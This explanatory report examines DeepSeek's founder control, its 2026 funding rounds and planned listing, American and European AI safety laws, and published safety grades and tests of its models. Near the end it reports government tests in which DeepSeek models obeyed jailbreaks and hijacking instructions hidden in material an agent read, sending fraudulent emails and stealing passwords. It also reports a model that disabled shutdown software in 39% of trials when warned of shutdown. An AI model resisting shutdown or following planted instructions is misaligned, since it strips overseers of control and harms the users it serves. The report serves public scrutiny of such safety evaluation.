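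OpenAI's history also supports the argument. In November 2023 its board, which had no duty to maximise profit, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and main cloud provider, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Whether or not the board was right to dismiss him, Microsoft's offer made its decision much harder to sustain.

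However, being free to wait does not give a developer a reason to do so. Liang's stated aim is greater intelligence, and a researcher can be as impatient to publish a new model as an investor is to sell it. DeepSeek may have delayed a model over safety concerns, but it has never said so. Trading firms that use their own money have the same freedom and do not always use it well. With no clients to withdraw their money or force a sale, such a firm can sit out a bad market, but it can also hold a losing position for longer.

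Relying on internal funding also made it harder for DeepSeek to keep researchers. AI researchers expect part of their pay in shares or options, and DeepSeek's options had no market price because no outsider had bought into the company. 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026) links this to the loss of several leading researchers. Guo Daya, who worked on R1, went to ByteDance, and others left for Xiaomi and Tencent. Some of those who left worked on images and video, according to 虎嗅网, so they may have left because DeepSeek was not pursuing their field.

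### Two funding rounds in 2026

High-Flyer could pay for Fire-Flyer 2 but probably not for a cluster as large as DeepSeek now needs. If a fund with 70 billion yuan earned 56.6%, High-Flyer's average return in 2025, and its managers kept a fifth of the profit, they would collect about 8 billion yuan before expenses in an exceptionally good year. DeepSeek raised about twenty times that amount in 2026.

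The first round closed in June and raised about 51 billion yuan, or $7 billion. Liang put in 20 billion yuan of his own money. The internet company Tencent contributed about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. Estimates of DeepSeek's value after the round were as high as about 400 billion yuan.

One outside investor bought shares in DeepSeek directly. The others put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, which holds the shares. In such a partnership, the limited partners supply most of the money and receive most of the profit, while the general partner makes the decisions, including how to vote. According to 金融界, the investors receive financial information and the first chance to invest in later rounds. 虎嗅网 adds that they got no board seats and cannot sell for five years.

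The exception was a state fund, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which bought its shares directly, kept its voting rights and was exempt from the five-year rule. It paid a little under 1 billion yuan, so its stake would be about 0.25%. 虎嗅网 reports that Liang holds 84.29% of the company after this round and 100% of the votes, but the voting figure cannot be exactly right if the state fund can vote. DeepSeek has not confirmed the terms.

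The second round was twice as large as the first. DeepSeek initially sought 50 billion yuan and raised about 105.5 billion, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026), which is based partly on company registration records. Those records show 31 investors in a new partnership. Liang owns 99% of the company that serves as its general partner. The partnership holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, which was worth about 615.5 billion yuan ($92 billion) after the round (Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026)). Tencent and CATL were again the largest contributors. China Mobile, China Telecom, the phone maker Vivo and the carmaker Geely also took part.

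State-linked investors provided about 27% of the money in the second round, up from 2% in the first, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Their money, about 28 billion yuan, would buy between 4% and 5% of the company. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) estimates that Liang still holds about 67%. His control exceeds that stake because his company also casts the votes attached to the investors' 17.3%.

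DeepSeek is preparing to sell shares to the public. In September it appointed its first chief financial officer, Yan Wentao, a former partner at the venture capital firm GL Ventures. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that DeepSeek had hired the investment bank CITIC Securities for a listing on Shanghai's market for technology companies. By then CITIC had begun examining the company but had not signed the formal agreement that Chinese listings require (金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* (2026)). DeepSeek reportedly plans to finish its accounts by the end of December, apply around the turn of the year and list in 2027 (钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*).

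### Which checks the new money adds

The investors can now see some of DeepSeek's finances, more than any outsider could before. They will presumably notice if the company spends billions on chips. But none of the reported terms gives them test results or a say over releases. Shareholders without votes can usually protest by selling, but the first round's investors can't sell for five years. They could refuse to fund a third round, but DeepSeek may not need one soon. It lost 715 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, according to 腾讯科技's *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构* (2026). At that rate, the 156 billion yuan from both rounds would last more than a century, though DeepSeek surely intends to spend it much faster, mostly on computing power. It can do so without going back to investors.

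The Chinese state can influence DeepSeek whether or not it owns shares. Its larger stake may give officials better information, and the national fund's direct vote gives them a formal place among the shareholders. It is less clear what they would use this for. 虎嗅网 interprets the fund's aim as making China self-sufficient in computing power, and an investor with that aim might want DeepSeek to move faster.

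Some of the new investors may matter more as suppliers than as shareholders. Tencent, China Mobile and China Telecom all run cloud services. If DeepSeek trains models on their machines, it will again have a provider that can count its computing operations and refuse to renew its contract. This check would come from the rental contract, which DeepSeek could have signed without selling shares.

At a company whose researchers could take chips from the training cluster without asking, a chief financial officer will want budgets and records of who approved what. Those records are useful in any later investigation, but the officer's job does not include judging whether a model is safe.

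A listing would add the most outside scrutiny. DeepSeek would have to publish audited accounts, disclose its dealings with High-Flyer, appoint independent directors and document its internal controls. Documenting those controls would go against Liang's preference for leaving rules unwritten. Investors would also learn how much of its computing power DeepSeek owns and how much it rents. CITIC would do much of the checking before the listing, but it has a financial interest in a high price because its investment arm put in nearly 8% of the money in the second round's partnership.

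Even then, a prospectus covers what could cost shareholders money. A model that helped a stranger attack a hospital's computers might not hurt DeepSeek's finances, and its shareholders might never hear of it. The American bank regulators' definition of model risk also leaves out harm to outsiders that doesn't hurt the bank.

DeepSeek had avoided pressure to release models, but the new money may also bring that pressure. Its revenue for those seven months was 475 million yuan, about $70 million, which is tiny for a company valued at $92 billion, and shareholders will expect it to grow quickly. In September DeepSeek advertised 150 new jobs in one product team, when it had about 300 employees. So far, though, its investors have very little power over how the company pursues growth.

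### Control at other developers

Founders control several of DeepSeek's competitors too. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta through shares with extra votes, and Google's two founders together hold about half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Other shareholders cannot outvote them in practice, but they get quarterly accounts, a yearly audit, independent directors and the right to sue. They can also show disapproval by selling their shares on any trading day, and the founders cannot use their votes to stop the price from falling.

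OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to give power to people who don't profit from a release. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and Anthropic has its Long-Term Benefit Trust. These bodies could in principle stop a chief executive, whereas nobody at DeepSeek can stop Liang. The events of November 2023 raise doubts about how effective such powers would be in a dispute with investors and staff, but OpenAI's directors at least had the legal right to act and enough information to try.

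If the Shanghai listing goes ahead, DeepSeek will probably end up most like Meta. The exchange allows founders to hold shares with extra votes, so Liang could sell a large part of the company to the public and still decide alone when to release a model.

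## Who bears the loss, and what the law requires

Liang Wenfeng can decide alone when DeepSeek releases a model, but much of the harm from a bad decision would fall on people outside the company. A firm that trades with its own capital loses its own money when a model is faulty, often on the same day, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. Harm from a general-purpose model might come much later and be hard to trace, since the victim of a cyberattack seldom learns whether the attacker used an AI model, or which company made it.

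### How much a firm will spend on controls

Imagine a company with a 10% chance of a serious accident each year if it spends nothing on controls. Every $10 million of yearly spending divides that chance by *e*, or about 2.7. If the company spends *x* million dollars a year and an accident would cost it *L* million, its expected yearly cost is

*x* + 0.1 × *L* × exp(−*x*/10)

where exp(−*x*/10) means *e* to the power −*x*/10. Another million is worth spending as long as it lowers the expected loss by more than a million. For any *L* above 100, that stops being true at *x* = 10 ln(*L*/100), where ln is the natural logarithm.

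A company can lose no more than it owns. If it owns $1 billion, it will spend about $23 million a year on preventing accidents, which leaves a 1% chance of one. If an accident would do $100 billion of damage, the right sum for society is about $69 million, which leaves a 0.01% chance. The extra $46 million would lower society's expected loss by about $990 million a year but the company's own by only about $10 million, so an owner who counts only the company's money will not spend it.

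The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. A court cannot collect more than a company has, so a company that could do more harm than it can pay for takes too little care and buys too little insurance. The problem is worst for small firms. In the example, a company with $100 million or less to lose spends nothing. A firm with a rich owner can also have little to lose, because limited liability means shareholders generally lose only what they put in. If DeepSeek owed damages it could not pay, the victims would normally have no claim on High-Flyer's money.

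A company also spends less if it expects to escape blame. If investigators could trace an accident to the $1 billion company only one time in ten, its expected payment would fall to $100 million and it would again spend nothing. Delay matters less, because a company that discounts future costs by 10% a year would still spend about $13.5 million if it paid ten years after the accident.

These figures are invented, and the argument is weaker for very valuable companies. Investors valued DeepSeek at about $92 billion in 2026. If an accident would destroy the company, it would spend $68 million a year under the formula, which is almost the right amount. But scandals seldom destroy large companies. If the accident would cost the company only 5% of its value, it would spend $38 million a year and accept about twenty times as much risk as society should accept.

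### Trading firms that had money at stake and still failed

The calculation assumes that a firm knows the odds. If the $1 billion company wrongly believed that its chance of an accident started at 1% instead of 10%, it would spend nothing on controls, even with all its assets at risk. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund, made this kind of mistake in 1998.

LTCM's partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics and had much of their own wealth in the fund. They bet mainly that the prices of similar bonds would move closer together. Each gap was tiny, so they borrowed heavily to make the bets worthwhile. By the end of August the fund held about $125 billion of assets, and a fall of less than 4% in their value was enough to wipe out the $4.8 billion of capital it had in January. Russia had just defaulted on part of its debt, investors were rushing into the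 safest bonds, and the gaps were widening in many markets at once, which was extremely unlikely according to LTCM's models. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, worried about what a forced sale would do to markets, brought the fund's main creditors together. Fourteen banks and brokers put in about $3.6 billion and took 90% of the fund.

LTCM's partners had every reason to get their models right but still got them wrong, and they did not bear all the risk. Once the fund's capital was gone, further losses would have fallen on its lenders, and a hurried sale of its positions would have hurt investors who had never dealt with it.

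High-Flyer's losses of late 2021 fell largely on its clients. Its machine-learning models had done very well until then. According to a 2020 company brochure, its flagship product had beaten a Chinese share index by a combined 120 percentage points in three years. Bloomberg's *Chinese quant whiz built DeepSeek in the shadow of a hedge fund* reports that some of High-Flyer's funds then suffered record drawdowns (falls from their previous peak). In December 2021 the firm told investors that it felt "deeply guilty" and that its AI had mistimed some trades and performed poorly when share prices swung widely.

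High-Flyer stopped accepting new money and said it would manage less and adjust its strategies. Three months later its head of marketing said that some clients who were sensitive to large swings should withdraw. Firms that depend on fees rarely give such advice. Its assets eventually fell by more than a third from a peak of over $12 billion. In 2024 it said it would close the products that bet on both rising and falling prices.

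This supports part of the incentive argument. High-Flyer could see the failure in its daily results, and its clients could see it too and were free to leave. The firm responded within months. But sharing in profits is a poor substitute for bearing losses, because a manager who takes a fifth of any profit and no share of a loss can gain from a bet that is bad for clients. On a $1 billion fund, an even chance of gaining or losing 20% earns the manager $20 million on average and costs the clients the same amount. Nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests that High-Flyer gambled this way, and a manager who loses clients also loses later fees.

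Trading firms' mistakes have also hurt other people. Knight Capital's faulty orders distorted prices for other investors, and some of Two Sigma's clients lost money through changes to its models that they could not see. Governments have responded with rules, though often slowly. After LTCM, American regulators mainly recommended better disclosure and more careful lending. Congress did not require most large hedge fund managers to register until 2010, after the much bigger financial crisis of 2008.

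### What the AI laws require

Governments have begun to regulate AI developers earlier than they did trading firms, before any catastrophe, but more lightly. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025 for general-purpose models; enforcement from August 2026 |
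| Revenue test for the fullest duties | Over $500 million, including affiliates | Over $500 million, including affiliates | Over $500 million, including affiliates | None |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year | Not routine, but the Commission can evaluate a model |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

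The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the template for the other two state laws. It deals with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will, in one incident, materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition also requires that the model do one of a few things, such as give expert help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escape its developer's control.

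A fall in share prices does not count as damage. That would exclude the nearly $1 trillion in combined value that, according to Bloomberg, Nvidia and other companies lost when DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors in January 2025. The exclusion is sensible, because a good new product often lowers the value of its rivals.

The California law requires every frontier developer to report on its models and on critical safety incidents, and to avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers, those whose revenue exceeds the law's threshold, have further duties and are the only ones that face the fines. They must publish a frontier safety framework, follow it and review it every year. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and explain how far outsiders were involved. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of models used inside the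 company, normally every three months.

The reporting duty covers few incidents. Tampering with a model's weights must be reported only if somebody dies or is hurt. A developer would probably not have had to report the 2025 edits to Grok, which changed a prompt rather than weights, or the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI meant to release.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains most of the same duties and also creates an office to enforce them inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Large developers must register with the office and share its costs, and privately held ones must name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. The office can add reporting requirements, so a financial regulator will help write rules for AI. The act does not explicitly let the office test a model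 or delay a release on safety grounds. An earlier version allowed much larger fines, $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) mainly adds a yearly audit. In the version the state Senate passed, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

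The audit checks compliance, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. But it also covers internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough power. A good auditor could use this to find out whether a developer's safety reviewers can force changes, which JPMorgan's validators could not do.

In Europe, the AI Act imposes the duties, and a code of practice gives developers one way to fulfil them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed only that chapter. DeepSeek and Meta are not on the Commission's list of signatories. They have the same legal duties but must prove compliance another way.

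European regulators also have stronger powers than the American states. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials evaluating a model can demand its weights and source code, and as much access as the developer's employees have. They can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. In an urgent case, if they find an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage, they can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. This last power is the closest these laws come to an exchange's power to suspend a member.

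### Whether a trading firm's revenue counts

All three states count an affiliate's revenue towards the $500 million threshold. They define an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller, whether directly or indirectly. High-Flyer should count as an affiliate of DeepSeek because Liang controls both.

This could decide whether DeepSeek is a large developer. Its own revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was about $70 million, far below the threshold. But if High-Flyer kept a fifth of its funds' profits in 2025, it earned more than $1 billion, which would put the two companies over the threshold together. In a weaker year they could fall below it. With DeepSeek's sales at their 2026 rate and 70 billion yuan under management, High-Flyer's funds would need to return about 18% for the companies to reach the threshold. DeepSeek's duties in California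 could therefore depend on High-Flyer's returns in the Chinese stock market the year before.

These are rough estimates, and the laws do not define gross revenue. If a fund's trading gains counted as well as the manager's fees, High-Flyer would meet the revenue test more easily. That test matters only for a developer whose model is above the computing threshold, and DeepSeek's V3 used about a thirtieth of the threshold amount.

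A proprietary firm as profitable as Jane Street would bring any AI company it controlled over the revenue threshold, even if that company had sold nothing. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors, but the definition requires control, which a minority stake may not give. Tencent's investment in DeepSeek came without voting rights, so Tencent's revenue probably would not count. Ubiquant and IQuest Research are harder to judge because their known connection is through members of the founding team.

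An affiliate's revenue can subject a developer to legal duties, but it does not make the parent company liable for harm. California can treat DeepSeek as a large developer because of High-Flyer's income. People harmed by a DeepSeek model would still normally have to claim against DeepSeek alone.

The European rule is less clear about parent companies. The European Commission's *Article 101* bases fines on the turnover of the model's provider, but does not specify whether that includes the rest of its group. At current sales, 3% of DeepSeek's own turnover would be a few million dollars, so the €15 million maximum would apply.

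### Foreign developers

The California law covers any person who trains a frontier model, with no exception for foreigners. The New York act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three state laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, which means practically every major developer in the world. *Article 2* of the EU's AI Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based.

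Enforcing these laws abroad will be harder. An American state may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no offices or assets in the country. It could try to stop local companies from offering the model, but a Chinese developer that gives its weights away has few American sales to lose. European officials can order a developer to hand over a model for evaluation, but the main penalty for refusing is another fine. If DeepSeek sells shares in Shanghai as planned, Chinese regulators would gain more influence over it, but American and European regulators would not.

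### How financial rules differ

Many financial rules specify what a firm's controls must do, such as the rule that American brokers must have pre-trade limits even if nothing has gone wrong. The state AI laws mostly let the developer choose its controls and then penalise it for breaking its own framework, so a developer can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. If it weakens its framework, the California law requires it only to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developers that dropped their pledges to pause could have done so legally.

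Banks must also hold capital against losses, which helps ensure they can pay for their mistakes. None of the three states requires an AI developer to hold capital or buy insurance against the harm its models might do. Their laws also give victims little help. Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 does not make developers liable for harm that occurs later, and Wilson Sonsini points out that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. Victims can still sue under ordinary law, but they would have to show that the model caused the harm. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced that February, proposed to block some of those claims by exempting developers that had published their safety protocols from liability for critical harms, unless they had caused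 the harms intentionally or recklessly.

The American fines would barely change the earlier calculation. If every accident also brought a $1 million fine, the company with $1 billion to lose would spend only about $10,000 more on controls each year. The European maximum is more serious for a large developer. It would be $1.5 billion for one with a turnover of $50 billion, and adding that to the $1 billion loss would raise yearly spending on controls from $23 million to $32 million. But developers are fined for breaking rules, so an accident might bring no fine. The state laws may do more good through disclosure, because customers, investors and journalists can use what developers publish.

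### The case for copying financial rules, and against

Shavell also argued in 1984 that safety rules work better than lawsuits when companies cannot pay for the harm they cause or are likely to escape being sued. Lawsuits work better, he argued, when companies know far more about the risks than regulators do, because the threat of damages makes them use that knowledge. Frontier AI developers probably could not pay for a catastrophe, and victims might never identify the developer responsible, which favours rules. But developers also understand their models much better than officials do, which makes detailed rules risky. A regulator that required the wrong test could make everyone spend money on it and feel safer than they should.

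A regulator can impose some duties from finance without understanding a model's parameters: insurance, a named executive who certifies the controls, or a yearly test of the system for withdrawing a model. Insurance would also give someone outside the developer a financial reason to examine its controls. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and they too could go bankrupt if the damage reached $100 billion.

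Critics object that such rules entrench large firms. Many compliance costs are fixed. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 5% of revenue for a developer earning $100 million and 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. The largest developers may even welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, and many small financial firms make the same complaint as the critics. Their objection is a good reason to be suspicious when a leading developer proposes a rule, though a rule can benefit a large company and still protect the public.

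California legislators took the objection seriously. In an analysis, the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed. Its revenue test exempts smaller companies from most of its requirements. Bank regulators similarly aim their new guidance on models mainly at larger banks.

However, smaller companies have the least to lose, and so the weakest reason to spend enough on controls. The computing threshold limits this problem, because training a frontier model is expensive, and counting affiliates' revenue covers a small laboratory with a rich parent company. But a start-up could raise billions from investors, train a model above the computing threshold and sell almost nothing. It would escape the framework, the Illinois audit and the fines until its revenue grew. The California Legislature acknowledged that smaller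 companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and could need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition of a large developer.

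## What the safety records show

American state laws take a trading parent into account only when counting revenue. They do not address whether such a parent makes an AI developer safer or more dangerous. The best evidence on that question comes from published gradings and tests of developers' models, but it is limited because only one large developer was founded by a trading firm.

Besides being founded by a trading firm, DeepSeek is Chinese, publishes its model weights and seldom answers questions from outsiders, and any of these could affect its results. Suppose a panel ranked nine developers, one of them trading-founded, and origin made no difference to safety. The trading-founded developer would come last by chance one time in nine. Researchers usually want odds of one in twenty or less before they treat a difference as real, so no ranking of these nine could meet that standard. In a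 ranking of three Chinese developers, DeepSeek would come last by chance one time in three.

There is little safety evidence from the smaller trading-founded developers. The main safety index grades neither IQuest Research nor Cosmic Dawn. IQuest's technical report includes refusal scores, but its own team produced them. Cosmic Dawn had published no code for anyone to test by November 2026.

A more useful comparison is between DeepSeek and developers that resemble it in other ways. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are Chinese and release open-weight models, but neither has a trading parent. Mistral in France and xAI in the United States also lack one, and both have poor safety grades.

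### Grades for nine developers

The broadest comparison is the July 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas and sent nine companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged them within each area, and then averaged the six area scores.

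The table gives the results for DeepSeek, for Anthropic, which came first, and for the four developers most useful for comparison. The letter grades are from July 2026.

| | Anthropic | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, December 2025 | 2.67 | 1.12 | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.02 | Not graded |
| Overall score, July 2026 | 2.66 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
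| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | D | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D | D- | D- |

DeepSeek's overall score of 0.47 is an F. Its six letter grades would average 0.23, so some reviewers must have given it better than an F even in areas it failed. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers found little or nothing of substance to assess in DeepSeek's risk testing, and little sign of a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability. The four companies without a safety framework, including DeepSeek, earned marks in that area only for signing general commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". DeepSeek's models also did much worse than most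 on safety benchmarks.

The institute advised DeepSeek to publish a framework, set up a whistleblower policy and do its own safety research instead of deferring to regulators. It gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud the same advice in the same words, and wrote that all three companies' ratings largely reflected the Chinese regulatory environment. In summarizing the reviewers' reasons, the institute did not connect anything at DeepSeek with a hedge fund.

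### Chinese developers without a trading parent

In July the three Chinese developers scored much closer to one another than to the leaders. DeepSeek trailed Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud by about 0.4 points, a little more than the difference between a D and a D+, and trailed Anthropic by 2.2.

Going by the letter grades, about half of DeepSeek's gap with Z.ai comes from current harms. That area covers four sets of safety benchmarks, along with privacy, watermarks, military use, past incidents and protection against users who retrain a model to remove its safeguards. Outsiders can run the benchmarks regardless of what a company discloses, so DeepSeek's lower grade probably reflects more than a lack of disclosure. Z.ai also releases its weights, so open weights do not explain the gap. Most of the remaining gap comes from safety frameworks. Neither Z.ai nor Alibaba Cloud has published one, but reviewers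 gave both a little credit for having dedicated safety teams.

Six months earlier there was almost no gap. In the December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek 1.02, between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. DeepSeek got a D for both risk assessment and governance and a C- for information sharing, and the institute praised DeepSeek's employees for becoming more outspoken about the risks of advanced AI. By July all three grades had fallen, and the institute listed no progress.

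DeepSeek's score fell 0.55 points between the two editions, more than its July gap with Z.ai. Liang Wenfeng owned and funded the company throughout that period, so its trading origin cannot explain the change. Changes in the grading may explain some of it. The institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and the panel lost two members and gained one. But Alibaba Cloud's score fell only 0.11 under the same changes.

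Z.ai also offers a small test of whether outside shareholders improve safety. Tsinghua University researchers founded the company in 2019, and it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), an American government evaluation. Its safety score fell from 1.12 before the listing to 0.88 after it. One company over six months is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the expectation that a planned listing in Shanghai will make DeepSeek safer.

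### Failing grades without a hedge fund

Mistral scored lower than DeepSeek, although it is subject to the European Union's AI Act and has signed the accompanying code of practice. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral's leaders consistently played down the risks of frontier AI and its models did badly on safety benchmarks.

xAI failed for different reasons. It has published a safety framework and done some testing for dangerous abilities, though with what one reviewer called "gaping holes", and it scored above DeepSeek in both areas. But reviewers gave it an F for current harms after reports that Grok had produced sexual images of children and undressed people in photographs. Its score fell by 0.52 between the two editions, nearly as much as DeepSeek's.

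A developer can clearly earn an F without a trading parent, and the July scores alone are not enough to tell which company a hedge fund created. DeepSeek's trading parent may still have affected its score, since companies can fail for different reasons, but this removes the main argument for such an effect.

### Points for answering questions

The five companies that answered the institute's survey all scored higher than the four that did not, though Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01. DeepSeek has not answered in either edition. Two companies answered in only one. Meta skipped December but answered in July, and its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32. xAI did the reverse and fell from fourth place to seventh.

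Other things besides the survey changed at both companies. Meta published a fuller framework, and xAI had the scandal over Grok's images. Companies with good practices also have more reason to describe them. Still, the index rewards participation directly. One indicator is whether a company completed the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute says it wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies. That is a reasonable aim for a campaigning nonprofit, but it means a low score partly reflects how little a company cares about the institute's opinion.

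A developer that tested its models carefully but told nobody would have a poor safety record. DeepSeek may partly fit this description, since it reportedly evaluated frontier risks but never published the evaluation. However, a trading firm's clients would not accept "we checked, but we can't show you" as evidence that its models work, and the public has no better reason to accept it from an AI developer.

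Graders can also reward different kinds of openness. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that promotes transparency in AI, assesses what DeepSeek discloses about how it builds its models. DeepSeek met only four of fifteen indicators about training data. It explained how it used AI-generated text to train R1 and, in general terms, how it filtered its data. It did not identify its main public datasets, name its web crawler or explain how it pays people who write training examples. Someone asked for the crawler's name on DeepSeek's GitHub page and got no reply.

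This is a surprisingly poor result for a company known for publishing its methods. A developer can give away a finished model without fully disclosing what went into it. One of DeepSeek's more useful disclosures came in the material accompanying R1's publication in Nature, where it acknowledged that the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it said it had not included them deliberately.

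### American government tests

Tests of the models depend less on what a company publishes. DeepSeek tested R1 for its September 2025 paper on the model and rated its safety as moderate. It compared R1 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, and found R1 safer when DeepSeek's filters screened the conversation. DeepSeek had an obvious interest in the result, although a "moderate" rating is not especially flattering.

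The American government published a much harsher assessment the same month. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure DeepSeek model, an updated R1, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents running on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow the attacker's instructions. In the simulation, some of them sent fraudulent emails or stole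 passwords.

CAISI had a stake in the comparison too. The Trump administration had told it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the report showed "American AI dominates". Bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 94% to 8%. But the study included no other Chinese developer, so it could not separate effects specific to DeepSeek from effects of its country.

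In its next evaluation, CAISI looked only at ability and cost. It tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026, and in early December NIST still listed no later evaluation devoted to a DeepSeek model. Based on DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro seemed about as capable as leading American models from two months earlier. CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 5 points below Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but 16 points below on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private.

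CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, as a careful backtester would. It also reported findings in DeepSeek's favour, including that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

Despite its roots in quantitative trading, DeepSeek showed no more distrust of flattering tests than Z.ai did. Z.ai said that its GLM-5.2 model fell roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 42% on PortBench, just below the 44% of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and far below the 60% of the older Opus 4.6.

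CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 comes closest to a fair test of whether a developer's trading-firm origin affects its models' safeguards, because it also covered the safeguards of DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. All three are open-weight models from Chinese developers, and CAISI ran them on its own computers without extra filters, but only DeepSeek has a trading firm as its parent.

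Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did best of the three models. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it, and CAISI concluded that it was probably harder to hijack than DeepSeek's model or Moonshot's. It also answered fewer sensitive biology questions than those two, though still far more than the American models did. It never refused to help in ten tests of writing software to exploit security flaws. Moonshot, which has no trading parent, also did worse than Z.ai, so the result is stronger evidence about Z.ai than about the effect of hedge-fund ownership.

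The same assessment is less useful for comparing DeepSeek with American developers. CAISI tested the American models with all their makers' usual filters and the Chinese models with none. This is fair to someone deciding which model to install, because a downloaded model comes without its maker's filters, but it does not show how carefully DeepSeek protects people who use its own service.

### Tests in China

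Two Chinese safety groups tested newer DeepSeek models in the autumn of 2026. One of them, Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash, released that October. Fangcun took no money, computing time or special access from DeepSeek, according to *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The model behaved better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including one involving blackmail. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of trials. The figure fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

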